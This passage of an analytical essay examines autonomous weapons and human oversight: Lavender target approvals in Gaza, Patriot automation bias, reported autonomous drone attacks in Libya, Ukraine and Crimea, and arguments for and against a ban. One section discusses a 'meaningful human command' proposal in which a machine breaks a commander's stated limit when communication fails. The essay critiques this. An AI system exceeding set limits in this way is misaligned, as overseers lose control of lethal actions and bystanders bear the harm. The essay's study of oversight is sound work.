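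Some of the Israeli military's leaders had seen human judgment as an obstacle for years. In 2021, according to Abraham, the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 published a book under a pen name, calling for a machine that would remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the military, said that a machine produced 100 targets in a day in May 2021, whereas Israel had previously produced 50 a year in Gaza. One officer reviewing 100 targets in eight hours would have just under five minutes for each.

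### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military told CNN in April 2024 that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources and was not used to identify suspected terrorists, according to Tweakers' *'Israël gebruikt AI om doelen in Gaza te selecteren'*. The military also said that people were responsible for verifying that each target met the definitions in international law and in its own stricter rules.

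In a longer explanation in June 2024, it repeated that Lavender organizes intelligence and stressed that being in the database did not by itself make someone a lawful target. It said of its data tools generally, "They do not generate orders for strikes."

The military's and the officers' accounts conflict about whether Lavender identifies suspects, but they conflict less about approval. The military describes what its rules required, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. An army can require verification and still tolerate 20-second approvals. The military's denial would be more convincing if it included figures for how long officers took or how many names they rejected.

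The journalists' evidence is also limited, because Abraham's sources are anonymous and Fortune could not verify their claims. The 10 percent figure comes from the sources' description of an internal assessment that nobody outside the military has audited. *Naza*, a documentary that won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, adds testimony from soldiers about the army's methods in Gaza, but it is not fully independent confirmation because Abraham is one of its two directors. The reports of hurried approval are credible because several insiders described it against their own interest, but the exact error rate is much less certain.

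### Too much trust, and too little

Automation bias, the problem in the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites, could partly explain both cases. Hawley reports that unwarranted trust in automation was a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns. He argues that operators become complacent after long periods without an error, and that people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation and take longer to step in. He explains well how this happens, but his evidence comes from accidents, tests and a long career, and cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

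Some of this deference may have come from training and policy rather than bias, though. The Patriot crews trusted the computer because the Army had taught them to, and the Lavender officers reportedly had permission to skip the checks. Warning an individual officer about automation bias would not help much if his commanders still wanted the same number of approvals.

People can also trust a machine too little. Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who insist on checking every shot would be overwhelmed. The Air Force arguably made the same mistake when it imposed its ban after White's death. The ban prevented Patriot from shooting down more friendly aircraft, but it could have left troops defenceless against the missiles Patriot had been stopping.

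General suspicion is therefore not enough, because an officer also needs some way to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and an officer who has heard about automation bias refuses 10 at random. On average he will reject one wrong recommendation and nine correct ones.

Hawley thinks training can provide it if crews practise on difficult cases until they learn when the system fails. Before 2003, the Army mostly drilled fixed procedures, which made its operators as brittle as the software. Better design could also help. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, and the Defense Science Board called for new software and displays to give them more control. Crews still made mistakes in later tests, which suggests that a few extra lessons are not enough.

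### What real supervision requires

For about 20 years before 2017, American rules required "positive human control" of air-defence systems. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the term, and that officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting the requirement. The campaigners' demand for meaningful human control could prove just as vague and easy to satisfy unless it comes with conditions that someone can check.

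Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people need to understand a system's decisions, have enough time to make an informed choice, and be able to change or reject the result. In their example, a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program must be able to put her correction into effect. Their account is theoretical, but Patriot and Lavender make its conditions more concrete.

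A reviewer needs an independent source to check the machine's answer against, and enough time to make the comparison. More time is of little use without such a source. A second radar suffering from the same interference isn't independent, and neither is a second look at a Lavender score. A working link to the Tornado's controllers might have provided an independent check, and the raw intelligence on a man in Gaza would have provided one.

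Operators must be able to use their authority to refuse in practice. The officer directing the batteries on 2 April could have aborted the interceptors in flight, but only if he realized within seconds that his order had launched them. Patriot operators also had an incentive to fire, because firing at a symbol followed the rules, while holding fire against a real missile might have got their own crew killed. An army that wants its operators to refuse doubtful shots has to protect them when they refuse in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

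A heavy workload can make human review less careful. An officer who checks five names carefully in an hour may only glance at each one if his commander sends him 180 an hour, which leaves 20 seconds per name. Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem but use up some of the savings that made the software attractive.

Outsiders could test human supervision by checking how often reviewers refuse the system's recommendations. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and reviewers refuse one in a thousand overall, they catch at most 1 percent of the mistakes. A high refusal rate proves less, since reviewers may be refusing the wrong cases. To find out, an army could secretly add cases it knows to be false, with the weapons disconnected, and count how many its reviewers catch.

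## Reported attacks by drones that chose their own targets

Since 2021, United Nations investigators, a Ukrainian drone maker, Ukrainian specialists who examined wreckage, and a former Ukrainian defence minister have described attacks in which a drone looked for a target while out of contact with its operators. If these accounts are accurate, nobody had the chance to refuse to attack, as the Patriot crews and the officers who used Lavender did.

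Confirming that a drone chose its own target requires evidence that it could select and engage a target by itself and that it did so in that attack. A drone with this ability may still have been flown by a pilot or sent to a point that someone had picked on a map. Evidence that a drone has the ability is much easier to find than evidence that it used the ability in a particular attack.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

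In March 2021, a UN panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting there in 2020, when the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It named the Kargu-2, a quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that carries explosives and crashes into its target, and classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel said such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

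The panel's sentence about the hunt mentioned piloted drones and other munitions alongside the Kargu-2, without separating what each had done. The panel did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had operated autonomously, or report that one had killed anybody. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom also notes that nobody recorded a confirmed death. Many news outlets nevertheless took the panel's account to mean that a machine had hunted people on its own for the first time.

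The panel's description of the technology is also ambiguous. A drone with target lock can attack without a data connection too, but only after its pilot has marked the target. The word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 could search for targets on its own, but this is weak evidence because it is one word in a phrase that sounds like an advertisement.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, replied in 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious reason to say so, although the company had promoted the drone's machine learning in its marketing. If he was right, the drone needed a person's approval to attack, which is level 3 on Sharkey's scale.

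The evidence for an autonomous attack in Libya is weak. The panel gave good grounds for thinking the Kargu-2 was there, but very little information about how anyone used it.

### The "Terminator" trial near Bakhmut

The Bakhmut claim comes from a named source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. In June 2026 the British magazine New Scientist published an interview with him, after he spoke at a press event organized by Ukraine's embassy in London. He described a single trial about two years earlier, near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

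A military unit, which he did not name, sent ten quadcopters towards the front line. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

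If this is accurate, the attack resembles the depot commander's order to hit anything warm that crosses the fence, because a person chose the area and the time but not which soldiers to hit.

Kokhanovskyy was not at the attack and no recording of it exists, according to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, which also says he supplied the technology. The Hungarian report *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, from PCWPlus, says that his current company took no part but that he claims first-hand knowledge of the project. He could have supplied the technology through an earlier business, but it is unclear how much he saw himself.

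The date is uncertain too. Small Wars Journal dates the trial to about mid-2024, but Glavcom describes it as part of a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's best-known counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. The trial may have accompanied a smaller local counterattack, or someone may have misremembered the year.

The piloted drones gave only indirect evidence of the deaths. Artillery and ordinary drones were constantly killing people and destroying trucks around Bakhmut, so a body found after the trial may have had nothing to do with it. The evidence is weaker the longer the gap between the unit's last look at the area and the later check. If other weapons hit something in the search area once a day on average, at random times, the chance of at least one hit during the gap would be about 8 percent for a two-hour gap and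 about 95 percent for a three-day gap.

Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, questions whether the drones really selected their targets, since someone had reportedly programmed them in advance. The answer depends on what the unit programmed. If it had loaded the coordinates of a known truck, people had chosen the target and the drones worked like cruise missiles. If it had loaded only a route to an area and an instruction to search there, the software chose the target. Inshe TV's account clearly describes the second case, with a programmed flight followed by a search. Every autonomous weapon follows some program written in advance, so programming alone does not count against the claim.

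Kokhanovskyy had reasons to exaggerate. He makes drones, and he told reporters that the government and defence companies were discussing whether to relax its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. A story about drones that had already worked would help the companies' case. But the story was awkward to tell at his own government's event, because Ukraine says it keeps people in control. The result he described was also modest. If one drone hit each target, only three of the ten hit anything, far below the rates that Ukrainian interviewees have claimed for target lock.

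He said the ministry's ban was why nobody had used the technology more widely. The results may also have been a reason. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argued in response to the report that human control remains more effective at this stage of the war.

Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions about the trial, and Small Wars Journal wrote that Kyiv is unlikely ever to confirm it. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment had no part in the trial, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved. His statement does not rule out a secret trial by another unit.

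Kokhanovskyy's account is plausible and far more specific than the UN panel's. But it depends on one man who was not present, so it is too early to conclude that these drones were the first to kill people they had selected themselves.

### The Russian V2U and its missing radio

There is physical evidence for the V2U, a Russian attack drone. McAuliffe writes in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (Salon, 2026) that Russia reportedly fielded it in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who took apart crashed V2Us found a small computer for running artificial intelligence, made by the American company Nvidia. Variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had external communications equipment.

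Ukraine's military intelligence agency classes the V2U as a loitering munition equipped with artificial intelligence. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians, Marking Ominous Shift*, the agency says the drone's computer navigates by comparing pictures from the camera with stored photographs of the ground, so the drone does not depend on satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams.

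A drone needs a capable computer to recognize hills and roads on its way to a place that a planner chose, so the computer may be there only for navigation. The Ukrainian news site Censor.net reports that Ukrainian intelligence also found an Nvidia computer of this family in a new Russian missile, the S-71M, and said only that it might help guide the missile with artificial intelligence. Investigators cannot tell from the computer alone whether the software picks targets.

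The missing communications equipment is better evidence, because without a link nobody could have steered the drone, approved its attack or called it back. But the drone could still have flown a fixed route to fixed coordinates, so this also does not show that it selected a target.

McAuliffe goes further, writing that the V2U's systems are configured to let it select and attack targets after launch. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, believes that Russia uses the V2U to train its software. If so, at least some of the drones must have transmitted their images, because a drone without a link loses its images when it is destroyed. The version that Ukrainian intelligence described had a wireless adapter.

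The wreckage is fairly strong evidence that Russia built the V2U to find its own targets. It provides little evidence that the software chose the target in any particular attack, because the published findings cover the drone's parts and do not identify any victim the software selected.

### Three deaths at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

By the summer of 2026 the same design had appeared on the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced Russian drone shaped like a small aeroplane. Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. The news site Glavred quoted him as saying that it carried "only a camera and a computer". He had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U, and he called it "a bad sign". He also warned that a drone detector would no longer save people, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.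 Portable detectors pick up radio signals, and these drones may not send any.

On 6 July a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It struck the wall of a building next door and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died later of their wounds.

The New York Times published an investigation of the attack in August. According to The Insider's summary, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukraine considers these the first civilian deaths it has documented from a Russian drone with an experimental system of this kind.

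According to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, American reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, each with an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer inside. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the reporters' photographs was its product. The company said that it does not sell these computers in Russia and designed them for civilian users such as students and start-ups. The computers cost a few hundred dollars and are easy to get through resellers.

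The Ukrainian specialists also noticed that the drones had no antennas for remote control. They did not rely on that alone, because a drone on a fixed route would not need an antenna either. Their most important evidence came from an unencrypted computer. On it they found pictures of terrain and code which, in their view, showed that developers had trained the system to recognize and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the system a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

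This evidence is much better than the evidence for Libya or Bakhmut, because the code bears directly on what the software was for. But the specialists work for or alongside Ukraine, which benefits when the world sees Russian weapons as a new kind of threat. It is also unclear whether the unencrypted computer came from the drone that exploded on 6 July or from one of the intact ones. If it came from an intact drone, the conclusion about the three deaths depends on both drones having the same software.

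Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Ukraine's drones, told the newspaper that if the findings about 6 July held up, this would be the first documented case of such a Russian system killing civilians. She called the Nvidia computer the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous artificial intelligence.

It is uncertain how often Russia was doing this. Three days before the deaths, the Kyiv Post article *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported large-scale use. Digi24 also reported that the autonomous Molniya was in wide use in the region, but quoted Beskrestnov's view that both countries were only in the early stages of testing such systems in combat. Censor.net describes the Russian flights as a trial that ran from May to July. Both descriptions may be right, since a trial can involve many drones. McAuliffe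 says that no reliable figures exist and that drones with autonomous functions seem to be a small share of the millions that the two armies have used.

### What people chose on 6 July, and what software chose

In most accounts, people sent the drone to the petrol station and software took over when it arrived, but the accounts differ on how much the software decided. According to Censor.net, the Ukrainian researchers concluded that Russia had left the choice of target entirely to the computer. International Business Times describes the system as "operating entirely on its own", although it also reports that operators had sent the drone to the area around the station. McAuliffe describes a "less comprehensive" form of autonomy, in which operators selected the petrol station as the target area and the software picked the final point to hit.

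Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what its operators had already decided. If they had decided to destroy this petrol station, the software only chose which part of it to strike, much as a missile may steer for the middle of a ship that an officer has picked out. The Pentagon would probably call such a drone semi-autonomous. If the operators had only sent it to a district, and the software would have attacked any propane tank it detected there, the drone selected its own target under both the American and the Red Cross definitions.

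One way to tell whether the operators or the software chose the target is to ask what the drone would have done if the tanks had been gone when it arrived. If it would have crashed into the station anyway or broken off, the operators chose the target. If it would have flown on and attacked a tank at another station half a kilometre away, the software did. The code might show which it would have done, but the published accounts do not.

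McAuliffe's description seems the most accurate on current evidence. It fits the reports that operators directed the drone towards a specific station, and it still explains why the computer needed training on propane tanks.

Either way, the software was probably targeting tanks, not people. The three victims seem to have been bystanders, just as if a pilot had aimed at the tanks and hit the wall. Their deaths are therefore not an example of a machine selecting a person to attack, which was the subject of Sharkey's warning. The operators' choice to attack a city petrol station in daytime was also dangerous, because they should have expected civilians there. Even a careful human choice of target would not have protected the victims. Legal responsibility for such deaths is part of the wider debate about a ban.

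### The former minister's claim about Crimea

Ukraine appears to have tested a similar weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea in recent months. According to Censor.net's summary of the interview, he said that it had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and that no civilians had died. McAuliffe adds that the drone could select targets without communicating with a pilot, and that Ukraine was not yet mass-producing it.

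Fedorov was in a good position to know. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official policy that a person must verify each target, and officials seldom invent breaches of their own government's rules. But he had reason to announce early success. He was one of the main promoters of Ukraine's drone industry and had described full autonomy as the next step in warfare, while warning that it would take years of development and investment.

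His assurance about civilians is harder to accept than the rest. If the operators had no contact with the drones, they could not have watched who was near the targets. Satellite pictures taken afterwards can show a burned fuel tank, but usually not whether a night watchman was standing beside it. Ukraine could have other sources inside Crimea, such as intercepted messages or informants. Without them, it could say only that it had not heard of any civilian deaths.

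The Crimea claim is a little stronger than the Bakhmut one because a senior official made it about a recent programme, but no published wreckage, recording or list of attacks supports it. The targets were again objects, although any soldiers near them were in danger.

### The CSIS finding, and its date

In a CSIS report of March 2025, Bondar found that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. All these claims seem to conflict with that finding, but the report does not cover Libya, and it came out more than a year before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and well before the "recent months" Fedorov referred to. Russia was reportedly just beginning to use the V2U at about the time of publication, and the version without communications equipment turned up only late that year.

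Of the attacks described here, only the Bakhmut trial clearly happened in Ukraine before the CSIS report. Bondar's interviewees may not have known about a single secret trial by one unit, or they may have known but not counted ten drones on one day as a capability the army had. Her finding makes the story of the trial somewhat less likely, because people in the industry talk to each other, but does not disprove it.

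Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, concluded more narrowly that neither army had used drones with artificial intelligence or machine learning "at scale" as of early June 2025. That conclusion has held up better because it allows for trials and early models. Bondar's comments on the Zaporizhzhia attack show that she was open to new evidence by August 2026.

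The CSIS finding therefore can't be taken as a description of late 2026. But McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that a battlefield dominated by autonomous drones had still not arrived. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that artificial intelligence could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as next year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). This implies that he thinks people still lead most of them.

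### Why autonomy is hard to prove

A drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that does not, because the difference may be a software setting. A pilot can control an aircraft on one flight, and the same aircraft can search for targets on its own on the next. A witness on the ground would see the same dive and explosion in both cases.

A successful attack also destroys much of the evidence. The drone's computer is close to the explosives, so investigators learn most from drones that failed to explode. These can mislead investigators, since a drone may have failed because its software was unfinished, which would make it a poor guide to the drones that worked.

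People who know how a drone chose its target often have reasons to hide or exaggerate its autonomy. Manufacturers advertise complete autonomy because armies will pay for it, and a buyer has little reason to tell the public if the product disappoints. An army that wants to look lawful will deny using such weapons but may readily accuse its enemy of using them. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister says that a human should make the final decision, although artificial intelligence would make it "easier to decide". This describes what should happen and does not rule out a trial in which no human made the final decision.

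Governments can also mislead with true statements. McAuliffe explains that Russia counts a weapon as under human control if people can set its parameters or switch it off, even if nobody verifies each target. By that definition, a Russian official could truthfully say that people controlled a drone that had picked its own victim, if someone had set the search area.

Investigators therefore have to combine clues, some of which are much more informative than others. Suppose an investigator has a wrecked drone and three possible explanations for how it reached its target. With the invented numbers below, he at first thinks a pilot steering by radio is by far the most likely.

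He first finds no antenna. We assume that only 1 in 100 radio-piloted drones would leave a wreck without one, because the antenna burned or broke off, while all drones of the other kinds would. He then finds software for recognizing targets, which we assume is on 1 in 10 radio-piloted drones, 1 in 20 drones on fixed routes, and all drones that choose their own targets. For each explanation, he multiplies his starting probability by the chance of each finding, then scales the results to add up to 100 percent.

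| Explanation | At the start | After finding no antenna | After also finding target-recognition software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot steered it by radio | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| It flew a fixed route to chosen coordinates | 15% | 72% | 13% |
| It chose its own target | 5% | 24% | 86% |

The missing antenna nearly rules out a pilot steering by radio, but it leaves a fixed route three times as likely as an autonomous choice. Only the software evidence makes an autonomous choice the more likely explanation, so the code from Zaporizhzhia matters more than the missing antennas. The V2U case would be stronger if Ukraine published similar findings about that drone's software.

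The table leaves out drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. These drones don't need a control antenna either, and both armies fly large numbers of them. An investigator who finds no antenna should look for a spool of cable before concluding that nobody was flying the drone.

### Evidence that would settle a case

To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators would need its computer, with the data intact, and proof of which attack it came from. They should also check that the drone had no working radio, since a small receiver can sit inside the body with no visible antenna, and search the crash site for a control cable. If Ukrainian monitors recorded the radio spectrum around the target, the recording could show whether anyone was sending commands at the time.

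The software should show what the drone would look for and whether it needed a person's approval before attacking. People can still disagree about what code does, so a laboratory could run the recovered computer without explosives and show it pictures of different places. The drone can choose its own targets if the computer repeatedly selects a tank that nobody has marked, but not if it responds only to one stored location.

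A flight log would be even better evidence, because it can show whether the drone chose its own target, not only whether it was able to. The most useful log would record when the drone detected its target, when it committed to the attack, and whether any command arrived in between. A person chose the target if it was already in the drone's computer at launch, but the software chose it if it first appeared during the flight with no incoming message.

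Logs can be forged and computers swapped, so somebody other than the two armies should examine them. A UN panel or a neutral country's laboratory could do it, if the army holding the wreckage allowed it and could show who had handled the parts since the crash. The crew's orders would also help, and in the Zaporizhzhia case they would show whether the operators had named one petrol station or a whole district as the target.

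Ukraine could probably settle the Bakhmut claim without any wreckage. The unit that ran the trial would know what it loaded into the ten drones, and it may still have earlier pictures of the area and video from the piloted drones that checked it afterwards. Ukraine is unlikely to release these images, perhaps mainly because doing so could embarrass the government.

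## The campaigners' case for a ban, and the replies

Campaigners began working for a ban on autonomous weapons more than ten years before the UN panel's report on Libya. In 2009 Sharkey and other scholars founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), whose members work in fields such as robotics, law and philosophy. Three other founders, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, each made an argument that campaigners still use. ICRAC then helped found Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that launched in 2013. It now has over 250 member organizations in more than 70 countries, according to the coalition's *The story so far*.

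### What they want to ban

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, called for a total global ban on developing weapons that choose and kill people by themselves. Richard Moyes, then the coalition's coordinator, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that the coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any others that cannot be used with meaningful human control. Armies could keep the rest under new rules.

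Moyes accepts missile defences because their operators control them effectively. He would ban a weapon that keeps learning new targets after launch, or one whose user cannot limit where and for how long it operates. He was not sure that any existing weapon clearly failed these tests, though he put the HAROP, an Israeli loitering munition that can search a wide area for a long time, on the boundary. The ban on targeting people would affect existing equipment. Moyes said that sentry guns on the Korean border could fire at people automatically, but that nobody was using them in that mode.

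Under these rules, the commander of the fuel depot could let an automatic gun shoot down rockets but not fire at a man by the fence, however accurate the gun was.

Asaro, speaking for ICRAC (2025) at the United Nations, also wanted to limit automated attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, and exclude civilian objects that an army is using. A drone could then never search for propane tanks by itself, even at a petrol station that supplied enemy trucks. This would matter in practice because fuel stores were among the reported targets in both Zaporizhzhia and Crimea.

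### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British group that Moyes directs, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. Campaigners feared that weapons would soon operate unsupervised over large areas for long periods. The phrase spread quickly, but governments and scholars never agreed on a definition.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on two earlier reviews to list what most definitions require:

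1. Operators have the training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon.
2. They can change or stop what it is doing, and have time to understand the situation first.
3. Designers have tested the weapon enough to show that it is predictable and reliable.
4. People are accountable for it at every stage, from design to disposal.

Moyes's own version is less strict about stopping an attack. He told the Lords committee that users must understand what will trigger the weapon and be able to limit the area and duration of its use. A commander can do both before launch. If he sends a drone with no radio link to search an empty stretch of sea for enemy radars for ten minutes, he meets Moyes's conditions but fails the second requirement on the list, because he cannot call the drone back. Any army that faces jamming will care a great deal about which version a treaty adopts.

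### The proposal for "meaningful human command"

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong goal. They find it paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then restrict them until people can supervise everything they do. An enemy may also cut the link that supervision depends on. They would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", a term from a 2023 paper by Devitt. She suggested that commanders write instructions for a machine in advance, much as patients write directives about future medical care.

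Hepworth and colleagues base their version on *mission command*, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. They illustrate it with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to consult him before any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. When its message to the commander does not get through, the vehicle takes the detour anyway because its main task is to save the soldier. The commander approves once he hears about it.

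That is sensible behaviour for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon, whose limits matter most when breaking them seems useful. Suppose the depot's commander tells an armed drone to protect the fuel and never to fire beyond the fence. The link fails, and the drone detects a man outside the fence with a tube on his shoulder, which could be a weapon or a drainpipe. Software that put the purpose of its orders above their limits would shoot him.

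Making some limits absolute could repair the proposal. A deeper difficulty is that Hepworth and colleagues aim to build suitable constraints and preferences into the machine rather than predict everything it will do. Moyes asks for almost the opposite, a user who can foresee what will set the weapon off. Mission command works among soldiers partly because an officer knows his sergeant and can punish him, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not apply to machines. Their idea seems useful for organizing unarmed robots, but too permissive as a standard for weapons that choose which people to attack.

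They also attack a stricter idea of meaningful human control than the one Moyes defends. They define it as direct oversight with the power to intervene, which jamming can make impossible. Limits on time, place and target still work when communications are jammed.

### Can a machine tell a civilian from a fighter?

Sharkey argues that robots lack three things they would need to obey the duty of distinction. Their sensors cannot reliably separate civilians from fighters, or recognize people who are wounded or surrendering. Programmers have no definition of a civilian they could turn into code, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also have no common sense to help them interpret what they detect.

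Sharkey gave the Lords committee an example. American marines in Afghanistan had caught a group of insurgents in an alley and were about to shoot when they noticed that the men were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let them pass. Sharkey said a programmer could add a rule against shooting people with coffins, but then all insurgents would carry coffins. The story illustrates how an enemy can exploit a fixed rule, but it is weaker evidence about distinction, since the men may still have been lawful targets and the marines may have shown more mercy than the law required.

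Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the bomb and the angle that will do the least harm to bystanders, and American forces already use software for this. If 200 children were in a school near the target, such software might help reduce the deaths to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth the lives of 50 children. ICRAC argues that no program can decide this, because the values involved are not numbers and any numbers a programmer assigned to them would be arbitrary.

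Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who did research for the US Army, has given the best-known reply. He believes robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. An official report on the ethics of American troops in Iraq had disturbed him, and he pointed out that designers can build machines without the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. On this argument, a machine only has to behave better than real soldiers, who may be tired or have just seen a friend die.

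Arkin proposed software that would block any attack that broke programmed rules. One part of it keeps a number he calls guilt, which rises each time a person reports a violation. Once the number reaches a set maximum, the software removes every lethal action from the list of things the robot may do:

if *V*(guilt) ≥ *Max*(guilt), then permitted lethal actions = ∅

Sharkey compares this to a thermostat, which cuts off the heat at a certain temperature. He would call it a "weapons disabler", because the word "guilt" makes people imagine a robot with a conscience. He also points out that Arkin's software had no sensors and depended on other people inventing a way to tell a wounded soldier from a baby.

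Sharkey is right about the language, but a machine could spare civilians without having a conscience. The important question is whether fewer civilians would die, and neither man had evidence from real battles. Sharkey's claims about sensors have also proved too pessimistic. In 2012 he thought that machines might manage some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Cheap modules on Ukrainian drones can now recognize vehicles from a kilometre away.

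His other two points have held up better. As Moyes told the Lords, nobody becomes a lawful target because of how he looks, and even a man with a gun may be protected. Software that learns from past attacks might also treat a person's age, sex or skin colour as a sign that he is a fighter. Arkin's case is strongest on a battlefield where almost everyone in view is a soldier, and much weaker in a town.

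### A thousand people, twenty of them fighters

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters where the weapon is used. A drone's camera sees 1,000 people in a town, 20 of them fighters. Its software correctly classifies 95 percent of fighters and the same share of civilians. It therefore labels 19 of the 20 fighters as fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians. Of the 68 people it picks out, 72 percent are civilians.

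The table keeps the software the same and changes only the number of fighters.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as 95 percent accurate in every row. For only one in ten of its alarms in the town to be false, the software would have to classify 99.8 percent of the 980 civilians correctly, wrongly picking out only about 2 of them.

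A careful human check would help a great deal. If a person reviewed all 68 alarms and was also right 95 percent of the time, about 18 fighters and 2 or 3 civilians would still be flagged. This assumes that the reviewer does not repeat the software's mistakes, but a hurried reviewer probably would, because of automation bias.

The example leaves out how well soldiers would do without the software. A frightened soldier who was right about only 90 percent of civilians would wrongly pick out 98 of them, twice as many as the machine. The figures therefore show only that a high accuracy rate is not enough to make a weapon safe in a town, not that soldiers would be safer than the machine.

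It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be misjudged. The mistakes might instead fall mostly on farmers carrying long tools, and the software could misjudge the same farmer every day. Accuracy could drop in battle, where fighters disguise themselves and smoke hides people from the camera. A fighter the software classified correctly may surrender a minute later.

Finally, the example depends on each person having a correct label. Lawyers may disagree about whether a man who carried ammunition yesterday is a fighter today. Even a perfect classifier could not determine whether attacking one fighter would justify the danger to the people next to him.

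### Being killed by a machine

Some campaigners would object even if the weapon never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, wrote that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter." Asaro, who quoted Heyns in his statement for ICRAC, argues that killing a person can be justified only by weighing moral values, such as the worth of a life. In his view, a computer cannot weigh these values because it does not understand anything, so a death that an algorithm decides on is arbitrary and violates the victim's dignity. He thinks all of humanity shares in this loss of dignity, as it does with slavery and torture.

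He also distinguishes between attacking a tank, even though people may die as a result, and attacking people directly. He argues that the purpose of force in war is to remove a threat, but that a machine built to find and kill people makes their deaths the goal.

The obvious reply is that the victim is no better off if a person shoots him. Gunners who kill a conscript with an artillery shell don't consider his individual worth either, since they probably never see him. If dignity rules out the drone, it seems to rule out most of the weapons armies have used for a century. Asaro's point about tanks has a similar weakness, because a human sniper also aims directly at a person. He also assumes what he needs to prove when he says that deaths decided by an algorithm are arbitrary "by definition".

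Still, the reply goes too far if it means that only the outcome matters. A prisoner whom a court condemns after a fair trial and one whom the guards pick by lottery both die, but the second has suffered an extra wrong. People care about how others decide to kill them. In the artillery case, an officer at least judged that these soldiers should come under fire at that moment, and he could have decided otherwise.

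On this reading, dignity requires somebody to give real thought to each attack. That would rule out a drone that finds and attacks people by itself, but also condemn an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name from Lavender. The argument is therefore less about machines than about killing without thinking.

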